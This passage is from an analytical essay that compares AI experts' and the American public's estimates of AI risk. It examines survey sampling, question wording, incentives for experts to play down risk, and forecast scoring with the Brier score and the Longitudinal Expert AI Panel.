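Industry respondents were slightly less concerned than academics on the first three statements, as expert minimisation predicts, and slightly more concerned on the other three. The difference on the first statement was about 0.3 points, which is what chance would typically produce with at most 18 people from industry and 73 academics. A larger share of the industry group wanted AGI as soon as possible (36% against 23%), but that 36% was only about six people.

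The large differences are between safety researchers and everyone else, and three explanations fit them equally well. Safety researchers know the arguments best, their careers depend on the danger being real, and most of them presumably chose the work because they were already worried. Their answers could also account for much of the link between knowledge and concern. They were much less likely than the others to think the risks overstated. If they also scored two points higher on the familiarity scale, where scores typically vary by about 1.3 points, this small group would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated, even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else.

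Field's survey included an experiment that tests the knowledge explanation more directly. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on AI systems whose aims don't match ours. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If ignorance of the arguments kept concern low, reading the warnings should have raised it. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading can't teach much of a research field. The experiment therefore shows that one short text doesn't persuade sceptics, but not whether deeper knowledge of the subject would.

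### Anthropic's staff and the American public

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff at Anthropic, a frontier AI company, mostly the same questions in August 2026. Anthropic published the results itself in October, a few weeks before it began marketing its shares to investors.

Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes how the company collected the answers. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. The 1,334 employees came from every department and answered an internal poll. The researchers excluded "don't know" answers from the public, which removed 12% to 21% of public respondents on each question. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

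The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do, but staff expected much faster progress:

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

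The second and third rows cover only members of the public who have jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

None of these questions is about risk, but the survey also asked about unemployment. Staff who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar among the public. The link would have been weak if staff had been protecting their company's reputation by boasting that AI will soon do most jobs while denying that many people will lose theirs. Park reports that the researchers concluded the groups probably share the same theory of the labour market and differ only in their experience of what AI can do.

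As an invented example of such a link, suppose that people in both groups expect one more point of unemployment for every extra ten points in the share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do. The share staff expect is 47 points higher than the share the public expects. If the two groups would otherwise expect the same unemployment rate, staff would expect a rate nearly five points higher than the public would, and the people who build AI would be the more alarmed group on this harm.

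A similar link among staff and the public between expecting to lose work to AI and expecting high unemployment doesn't prove that staff judge unemployment fairly, since they might still expect less of it than the public at every level of automation. The link may also come partly from temperament, because pessimists might expect both.

Anthropic also had an interest in the results. When the researchers entered people's answers in the company's economic model, the median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. Investors who believed the second figure would presumably pay more for Anthropic's shares. But the link between automation and unemployment would be hard to use in advertising, so it is the more informative result for judging whether experts minimise the risks.

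### Alarm and money in 2026

Insiders became more openly alarmed in 2026, as their financial stakes grew. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned of extinction. By 10 November, Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, according to its *Announcements*. Later that month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a public company worth $1 trillion.

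Few people had more to lose from strict regulation than the executives who signed in July, and they signed under their own names. An executive who says publicly that the industry might lose control of its products could frighten customers, staff and regulators. The executives' signatures are therefore hard to reconcile with a simple claim that experts play down the risk.

However, the employees' statement was more limited than some coverage suggested. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the US government to slow AI development. They had actually asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is only 3% could sign the statement, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can still be worthwhile.

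Signing also put the companies at little disadvantage. According to the statement, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. An executive worried about losing customers to a rival would worry much less about a rule that also binds the rival. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, noted that senior executives at competing companies had signed, which we would expect if they all saw an advantage in common rules. The executives could fully believe the warning and still have this incentive.

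Executives also had growing incentives to speak up besides the advertising value of a warning. A company that sells shares in the United States has to tell investors about the main risks it faces, so its executives would have had trouble publicly denying risks that the company was disclosing in its prospectus.

The signatories chose to sign, so it is hard to know how typical they were. Anthropic's August staff poll alone got more responses than the July statement got signatures from all the companies together. Most employees didn't sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, stayed silent to protect their careers or never saw the text. The September warnings came from even fewer people. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but those who kept their shares still have money at stake.

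A company's staff also changes. Nolan's November article describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped create it. If worried employees leave and are replaced by people attracted mainly by the share sale, average concern will fall even if nobody changes their mind. If worried employees stay because they think they can do more good inside the company, average concern could remain high however valuable the shares become.

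The most serious difficulty is that the evidence about AI changed at the same time as the stakes. Suppose that the best-supported probability of some disaster rose from 20% to 40% in a year, while a rising share price led employees to understate it by 7 percentage points instead of 2. Their estimates would rise from 18% to 33%. They would seem much more worried, even though self-interest was distorting their judgement more than before. So the alarm of 2026 shows that financial stakes didn't outweigh everything else, but not that they had no effect.

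Recent news may have prompted some of the alarm. ABC7 Los Angeles linked the July statement to a serious security incident at OpenAI, and several signatories wrote that recent progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, called the pace of progress "a shock".

The alarm extended beyond company employees. Sandle took the newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Opinion may have changed less than this suggests. In Field's survey, published in January 2025, 42% of experts wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" and 7% wanted it never, so about half were already against hurrying. But the two questions differ, since a person can want better AI systems next year and still want AGI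 to wait.

Opinions about how fast AI should develop depend on its risks, its expected benefits, and whether rival countries would carry on regardless, so a majority for slowing down is also not an estimate of risk.

If researchers did become more worried between 2023 and 2026, expert minimisation alone doesn't explain the change well. Their stake in AI's success had hardly weakened, so something else must have raised their estimates, most obviously the progress of AI systems. But the change would fit the version of expert minimisation in which academics play down risks to protect their reputations. Once the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had warned publicly about losing control, a professor who said the same was much less likely to look like a crank. Some of the apparent change in opinion could therefore be a change in what researchers were willing to say.

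### Whether public alarm followed

Many Americans were worried about AI well before the warnings of July and September, which suggests that voters did not take their fears from experts. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. The second most common, at 56%, was that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. Voters also favoured slower development than experts did in 2023. On pace, the researchers seem to have moved towards the public's position rather than the reverse.

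These fears differ from the ones the insiders raised. A person who worries about losing a job to AI may never have thought about an intelligence explosion, so the 2025 poll can't show whether the public had anticipated the experts' concerns. It does show that any increase in public worry in 2026 started from a high level.

From 17 to 24 September, Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's August questions with 7,613 adults. Park reports that the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The public may have come to see AI as more powerful in those few weeks, but a belief that AI will make great discoveries is at least as likely to reflect hope as fear. Both rounds of the poll came after the July statement, so they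 don't measure what the public thought before it.

Even a clear rise in public fear after the warnings wouldn't show that the experts had caused it. Voters could have been reacting to the same security incidents and new products as the experts, or to a colleague losing their job. Voters who did raise their estimates because well-informed people sounded worried would be using evidence sensibly, unless the experts were exaggerating.

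The public's response also affects the size of the risk gap. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the risk at 20% and the public puts it at 40%, and that events then raise the experts' estimate to 35%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 if the public's estimate doesn't change, but stays at 20 if the public's estimate also rises by 15 points, even though both groups are then much more worried. If experts keep raising their estimate and the public doesn't, the experts' estimate will eventually exceed the public's. Critics might then call experts alarmist and the public complacent, with no better evidence about which group was right.

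## How sampling and question wording change the gap

Experts and voters can give different estimates of AI risk even without career interests among experts or fear among voters. The two groups may differ in sex, age or nationality as well as in what they know about AI. People with the same belief may also give different numbers depending on how a pollster asks the question.

### Who answered in 2023

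For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the top three machine learning conferences in the previous three years. Only 118 of them, about 1.5%, completed the survey. With a response rate that low, small differences in people's willingness to reply can noticeably change the average. Suppose half of the 8,000 put the chance of some harm at 10% and the other half put it at 30%, so the true average is 20%. If 1% of the calm half and 2% of the worried half reply, the survey gets 40 calm answers and 80 worried ones, and the average is 23%. If the reply rates were reversed, it would be 17%.

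The email's subject line, "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", probably attracted people who already thought about those risks and put off people who find the subject silly. If so, the experts' average was too high, and a full response would have widened the gap. But the email also offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work and warned that the survey would close after a fixed number of replies, which may have attracted people who mainly wanted the money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that their sample could contain too many concerned experts or too many unconcerned ones.

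Voters came from an online platform that pays people to take surveys. The advertisement they saw had the vaguer title "Survey About Societal Issues", although its summary mentioned risks from AI.

| | Experts | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and kept | 118 | 396 |
| Recruited from | Worldwide | United States |
| Men | 99 | 196 |
| Women | 13 | 182 |
| Average age | 32 | 44 |
| Payment | $50 | $10 |

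The team weighted the voters' answers to match US registered voters on characteristics such as age, education, income and party. Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because some people's answers count several times as much as others'. The 396 voters provided about as much information as 141 voters chosen at random would have. If answers typically vary by 25 points, the random error in the difference between the two groups' averages is about 3.1 points, rather than the 2.6 calculated from the full count of 396 voters.

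### Sex and age

Women tend to see more risk than men in many hazards, as they did among the British toxicologists and in the 2001 American terrorism survey. The same is true of AI, even among experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that male experts were more optimistic than female experts.

Among the 2023 respondents who identified as men or women, women made up 12% of the experts and 48% of the voters. If women in both groups gave estimates ten points higher than men's, the difference in the share of women would alone produce a gap of nearly 4 points. The paper mentions no adjustment for the experts' sex.

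Comparing male experts with male voters would remove this part of the gap, but it might also remove some of the effect of voter alarmism. In the terrorism survey, differences in emotion explained most of the difference between men's and women's estimates. If the same is true of AI, women's higher estimates may partly reflect fear. Female experts would presumably feel some of that fear too, so including more of them in the expert sample would have narrowed the gap.

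The age difference between experts and voters may instead make the gap look smaller. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI became more negative in 2026, particularly among young adults. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI's effect on jobs. If young voters were already gloomier than older ones in 2023, comparing the experts with voters of their own age would widen the gap. But young people's opinions may have changed a lot since then.

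The researchers published their anonymised data, so anyone could compare the 99 male experts with male voters of similar age and education. The 13 female experts are too few for a useful comparison with female voters.

### The choice of experts

The 2023 survey counted conference authors as experts, and most of them build or study AI systems rather than the harm those systems could do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job (for instance at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or think tank) or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

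The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the specialists gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The average estimates were highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). Even if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the specialists put all 24 above 5%.

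These risk specialists are very unlikely to be playing down the risks. The public didn't answer the same questions, so the study can't show whether the specialists were more worried than voters. But it shows that a survey's result may depend heavily on whether its experts are conference authors or risk specialists.

The definition of a catastrophe explains some of the high figures. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low, even though the team raised it from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. If an expert added up the losses over time, a type of fraud that cost $25 billion a year would reach $100 billion in four years. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities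 of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much deadlier events, defined in one tournament as about 800 million deaths.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea could give 20 points to each level, putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If a third of the panel did this and the rest put catastrophe at 5%, the average would be 10%. There is no evidence that this many experts did, but an average of 10% doesn't mean that a typical expert believed 10%.

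Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who study AI-enabled weapons probably chose the subject because they thought the weapons were dangerous.

People who lead organisations working on existential risk and AI safety are more worried still. In a February 2026 survey before a summit for these leaders, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not only AI, and one attendee put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. People who thought these risks were negligible would have had little reason to work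 on them or attend the summit.

A researcher could therefore make experts look calmer than the public by surveying conference authors, or more worried by surveying attendees of a safety summit. Neither survey would show who was right, because the attendees' worry could come from knowledge or from self-selection, as with the safety researchers in Field's survey.

### How a change of format moved the public's estimate

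Evidence on wording comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Karger, the institute's research director, describes what happened in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

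When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 3%, so the risk gap was slightly negative.

The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them a list of events with known probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the risks again by filling in the X in "1 in X".

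| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Second estimate lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The researchers hadn't told these people anything new about AI, but several other things had changed, including the answer format. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the bottom, and anyone who wants to give a lower estimate has to use decimals. With "1 in X", people can make their estimate ten times smaller by adding a zero.

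The examples could help people correct a careless answer. Someone who says 5% may not realise that this is 15,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. But a list of tiny probabilities could also suggest that the researchers expect a tiny answer. In a follow-up, they removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thought these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might just mean that the risk was very low.

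The experiment introduced odds and examples at the same time, so we can't separate their effects. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high. We also don't know that the second answer was better. It implies that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a random newborn is to become president, which many people would presumably reject if someone put it that way.

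At the time of the interview, nobody had tried the same experiment on the experts or the superforecasters. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the format probably affected experts less, because most of them had already formed views on the subject. If the AI experts' estimate fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would go from 3% to about 1 in 33,000, which is 900 times the public's new figure. The gap would then be far larger as a ratio, but it would almost disappear in percentage points because both figures would be close to zero.

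The tournament's experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the report quoted in the discussion under the announcement. Many people in that movement treat preventing extinction as a priority. One commenter calculated that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the ones who found arguments about extinction most worth their time.

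The 2023 survey's likelihood sliders moved in 1% steps, so a person who thought extinction had a 1 in 10,000 chance had to choose 0 or 1. Machine learning researchers use probabilities at work and may be more willing to choose 0 or 1 for something they consider very unlikely, while a voter with the same belief might choose 5 or 10. This would make the likelihood gap widest for existential risks, which is what the survey found. The tournament's results are a reason to be cautious about this explanation, because its public participants gave a lower figure for AI risk than its experts did.

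### Fifty per cent as "don't know"

Some voters may have answered 50% because they had no idea, which, as explained earlier, would widen the gap on unlikely harms. The 2023 survey had no "don't know" option, though voters could skip questions. The slider was labeled every 20%, so it at least had no label at 50 to attract unsure voters.

Some people may answer 50% when they mean "don't know". In Anthropic's August 2026 survey, up to about a fifth of the public answered "don't know", which gives some idea of how many people might do this. Such answers affect a median much less than an average, so a minority who answered 50% can't have produced the tournament's median of 2%.

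Careless answers would have a similar effect, because random slider positions average about 50. The team removed only the four voters who failed all three attention checks. The median voter and the median expert each took about ten minutes to give 36 ratings, which is at most 17 seconds per rating, including time to read the scenario.

By a rough calculation, these ordinary effects could produce nearly the whole gap in likelihood estimates. If the survey's coefficients are on the log-odds scale, an expert average of 30% corresponds to a voter average of about 37%. If women give estimates ten points higher than men, 15% of voters answer 50% because they don't know, and the groups otherwise agree, the voters' average would be about 36%. That would require no minimising by experts, and no alarm among voters beyond whatever lies behind the difference between men and women.

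The same assumptions explain much less of the impact gap. An expert average of 50 corresponds to a voter average of about 66, but the two effects would raise the voters' average only to about 53. The inputs are invented, and other effects could work against them, such as worried experts being more likely to reply. Still, the likelihood gap is small enough that nobody should attribute it to fear or self-interest before ruling out more ordinary causes. The impact gap needs another explanation, which could be a difference in values rather than fear or self-interest.

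### What American polls measure

Polls from 2025 and 2026 offer a lot of evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI, but hardly any about how likely they think a particular harm is. Even a question containing the word "likely" may not measure likelihood. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three things that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). A respondent could choose nuclear war whether they put the chance of it causing extinction at one in a million or at 60%.

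Headlines can confuse expecting some harm with expecting more harm than good. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. A person who is sure that AI will harm them slightly, but expects it to help them more, would not be in the 55%.

The answer options matter too. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did, and only 39% said it does more harm. Gallup's harm figure would also have reached 55% if it had made the 52% choose a side and just under a third of them had chosen harm. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, while 27% expected an equal mixture.

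When a poll asks about "risk", respondents have to decide how probable something must be to count as one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% might call that a moderate or even significant risk, given what is at stake. So most of the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk might agree with the graduates who gave a median of 2% in 2022.

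The 17% are harder to reconcile with a low estimate. If "almost certain" means at least 90%, the national average would be at least 15% even if everyone else answered zero. But because of the word "could", some people may have meant only that AI is capable of the harm, as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. CBS News also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but worry, like the fears in the Chapman survey, isn't an estimate of likelihood.

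Many polls ask about the speed of AI development instead. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the exact wording of five from 2026:

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% slow down or stop |
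| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

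Support for a halt to AI development ranged from 12% to 48% in three polls taken within about two weeks. In the CBS poll, 12% chose to stop development, compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, taken about a week apart. News in between may have changed some people's minds, but the wording probably matters more. Quinnipiac's question described the systems as powerful, implied that nobody had properly evaluated their safety, and made stopping sound temporary. In the *Politico* poll, the main options were pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of the benefits, and 48% favoured a pause.

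Mentioning a middle answer may also reduce the share who say "too fast". YouGov's question named only the two extremes, though people could still answer "about the right pace", and 21% did. AP-NORC's question included the middle answer, and 27% chose it. The polls also covered different groups, since YouGov's figure is for registered voters and AP-NORC's is for all adults.

Answers to questions about speed also seem to reflect party politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave that answer in an AP-NORC poll, a 22-point difference. The difference was 27 points in the CBS poll, but only 10 points when *Politico* asked about the risk to humanity and compared Kamala Harris voters with Donald Trump voters. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, so some Republicans may have been judging his policy as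 much as AI itself.

None of these polls surveyed AI experts, so any estimate of a gap has to use experts' answers from another survey. In the 2026 survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported, more than half wanted to slow or stop developing the most capable systems. The researchers seem to agree with the public when compared with the 55% in the CBS poll, but could seem far more relaxed when compared with the 77% in Quinnipiac's.

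## Forecasts that events can check

The 2023 survey couldn't show which group was wrong because nobody knew the right probabilities, but events can help settle this. Suppose experts give each of 100 AI harms a 20% chance and voters give each a 40% chance. The experts were right if about 20 of the harms happen, and the voters were right if about 40 do, whatever either group's motives. We can't work out an event's probability from that event alone, since it either happens or doesn't. Over many events, the share that happen should come close to the average of the best-supported probabilities, which the earlier equations called *T*.

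### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a method for scoring probability forecasts, and researchers still use it. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

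As an invented example, suppose experts put each of five AI incidents at 20% and the public puts each at 40%:

| Incidents that happen | Experts' score | Public's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

With only one incident to score, the group with the higher forecast would win if the incident happened and lose if it didn't, however well either group had reasoned. Even if the experts' 20% were exactly right, the public would win one time in five. With five independent incidents, the public would still win about 26% of the time by luck. The experts' expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 64 independent incidents. The 2023 survey had 18 scenarios, and they aren't independent, because a sudden advance in AI would make several more likely at once.

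The score also bears on the arithmetic that defeated the 2023 survey. If a group's forecast is *T* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, its expected score on a question is

expected score = *T*(1 − *T*) + *b*²

The *T*(1 − *T*) term reflects the event's uncertainty and is the same for both groups. Subtracting the experts' score from the voters' removes it and leaves *b*(voters)² − *b*(experts)². If each group's bias is about the same on every question, this difference and the risk gap together determine both biases. With a gap of 20 points, a difference of 0.04 in the experts' favour would mean that the experts were unbiased and the voters were 20 points too high. Equal scores would mean that the experts were 10 points too low and the voters 10 points too high.

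On questions mostly unrelated to AI harms, ordinary people forecast somewhat worse than superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), a project that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reuses those forecasts, the superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.111 and the public's scored 0.145 (lower is better). The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions, so some of their lead may reflect effort.

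The public's score got worse, to 0.159, when the researchers used the average forecast for each question instead of the median. A few extreme answers can change an average a lot. The 2023 survey compared averages, so part of any error in the voters' figures may come from a minority of them.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey in June 2025 to collect AI forecasts that it could later score. The first three rounds included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Every question comes with rules for deciding the answer, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, whereas the median respondent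 to the 2023 survey gave 36 ratings in about ten minutes.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The public's median was 27 points below the experts', the reverse of the gap in 2023.

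Nobody can fully score the question until 2050 unless the event happens first. But experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of the event's overall probability, about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Both groups most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

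The panel also considered a far worse event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecast depended heavily on how fast AI advances:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI only assists human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

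The public gave a lower figure than the experts for the smaller event, but it may not do the same for the catastrophe. A person could, without contradiction, put the smaller event at 35% and the catastrophe at 20%, which would be below the experts' figure for the smaller event but far above their figure for the catastrophe. A pattern like this would fit the 2023 survey, where the likelihood gap was widest for existential risks.

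Panelists who were more optimistic about AI did not generally see less danger in it. A few weeks earlier, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public on the panel had said they expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters were the most hopeful group but gave the highest chance of a major accident or attack, while the public was the least hopeful and gave the lowest. An expert who is optimistic about AI may expect it to do a great deal, including some harm.

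### Why the public gave a lower figure

The question's precision may be part of the reason. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a period of 24 years, since the crash of one small airliner could reach it. An expert who thinks about hospitals, power stations and military drones will see many ways for AI to cause that many deaths, which someone who pictures a robot uprising may not consider. The 2023 scenarios were broader, and broad wording perhaps makes it easier for people to answer from general unease. But the two surveys differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the reversal to wording. In the 2022 tournament, a new answer format with examples changed the public's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000, so a reversal between two such different surveys shouldn't be very surprising.

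A habit of answering 50% when unsure can't explain this result. If the public had agreed with the experts except for some people who answered 50%, the public median would have been between 50% and 62%. The habit could, however, have widened the 2023 gap on unlikely harms.

The panel's public members are also unusual because most had taken part in earlier, demanding projects for the institute, some lasting several weeks. Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party, but this doesn't correct for their experience with surveys and forecasting. Someone who has made dozens of forecasts may have learned that dramatic events usually don't happen. The researchers compared public members who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress. This is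 some evidence that careless answers don't explain the public's views on progress, though the comparison didn't cover harm.

The most promising explanation is that the public expects less from AI. People who doubt that AI will run much of the economy have less reason to expect it to seriously damage any part of it. In the spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2025, the public also expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%.

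The same doubt seems to affect the public's view of benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. The panel's public gave fairly low figures for both harms and benefits. If they thought AI was powerful and malicious, we would expect high figures for harms and low ones for benefits.

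The public's expectation of slower progress probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point gap. If everyone agreed that the harmful event had a 75% chance if AI advanced quickly and a 25% chance if it advanced slowly, experts would have to put the chance of fast progress at 74% to reach their estimate of 62%, and the public would have to put it at 20% to reach 35%. The panel's experts and public have disagreed about AI's power by less than those 54 points. In 2025, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. So the two groups probably also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability.

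The reversed gap fits poorly with both explanations that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed. Voter alarmism predicts a higher figure from the public for a cyberattack that kills people, because such an attack is frightening. Expert minimisation predicts a lower figure from experts for AI errors in critical infrastructure, because those errors would embarrass the people who built the systems. A defender of the minimisation explanation could reply that the panel's experts include economists and policy specialists, who have less to protect than the conference authors surveyed in 2023.

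The panel's results weaken that reply. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. The differences they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. If a salary from an AI company strongly shaped people's expectations, the industry group should have stood out.

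This evidence has limits. Those rounds mainly covered AI's progress and adoption, and a company employee might forecast progress honestly while playing down accidents. Groups of 68 to 119 people could also be too small to reveal a modest bias. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and staff of the leading laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. Anthropic's staff expected far faster progress than the public did, so a panel with more of them might have shown a division.

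Ties to effective altruism could have skewed the results the other way, since 28% of the experts who responded had them, compared with 14% of those invited. The researchers gave these experts' answers less weight to correct for this, and the overall results hardly changed.

### The 2022 tournament's record

The best-known disagreement between AI experts and skilled forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters don't work on AI, so their low figure shows that well-informed people can reach a very low estimate without an interest in protecting the field.

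The Brier score is almost useless for settling this disagreement. The extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, and the experts would then score 0.0009 and the superforecasters 0.00001, a difference that one ordinary question could easily outweigh. Researchers therefore have to ask whether people who forecast nearer events well also agree about extinction.

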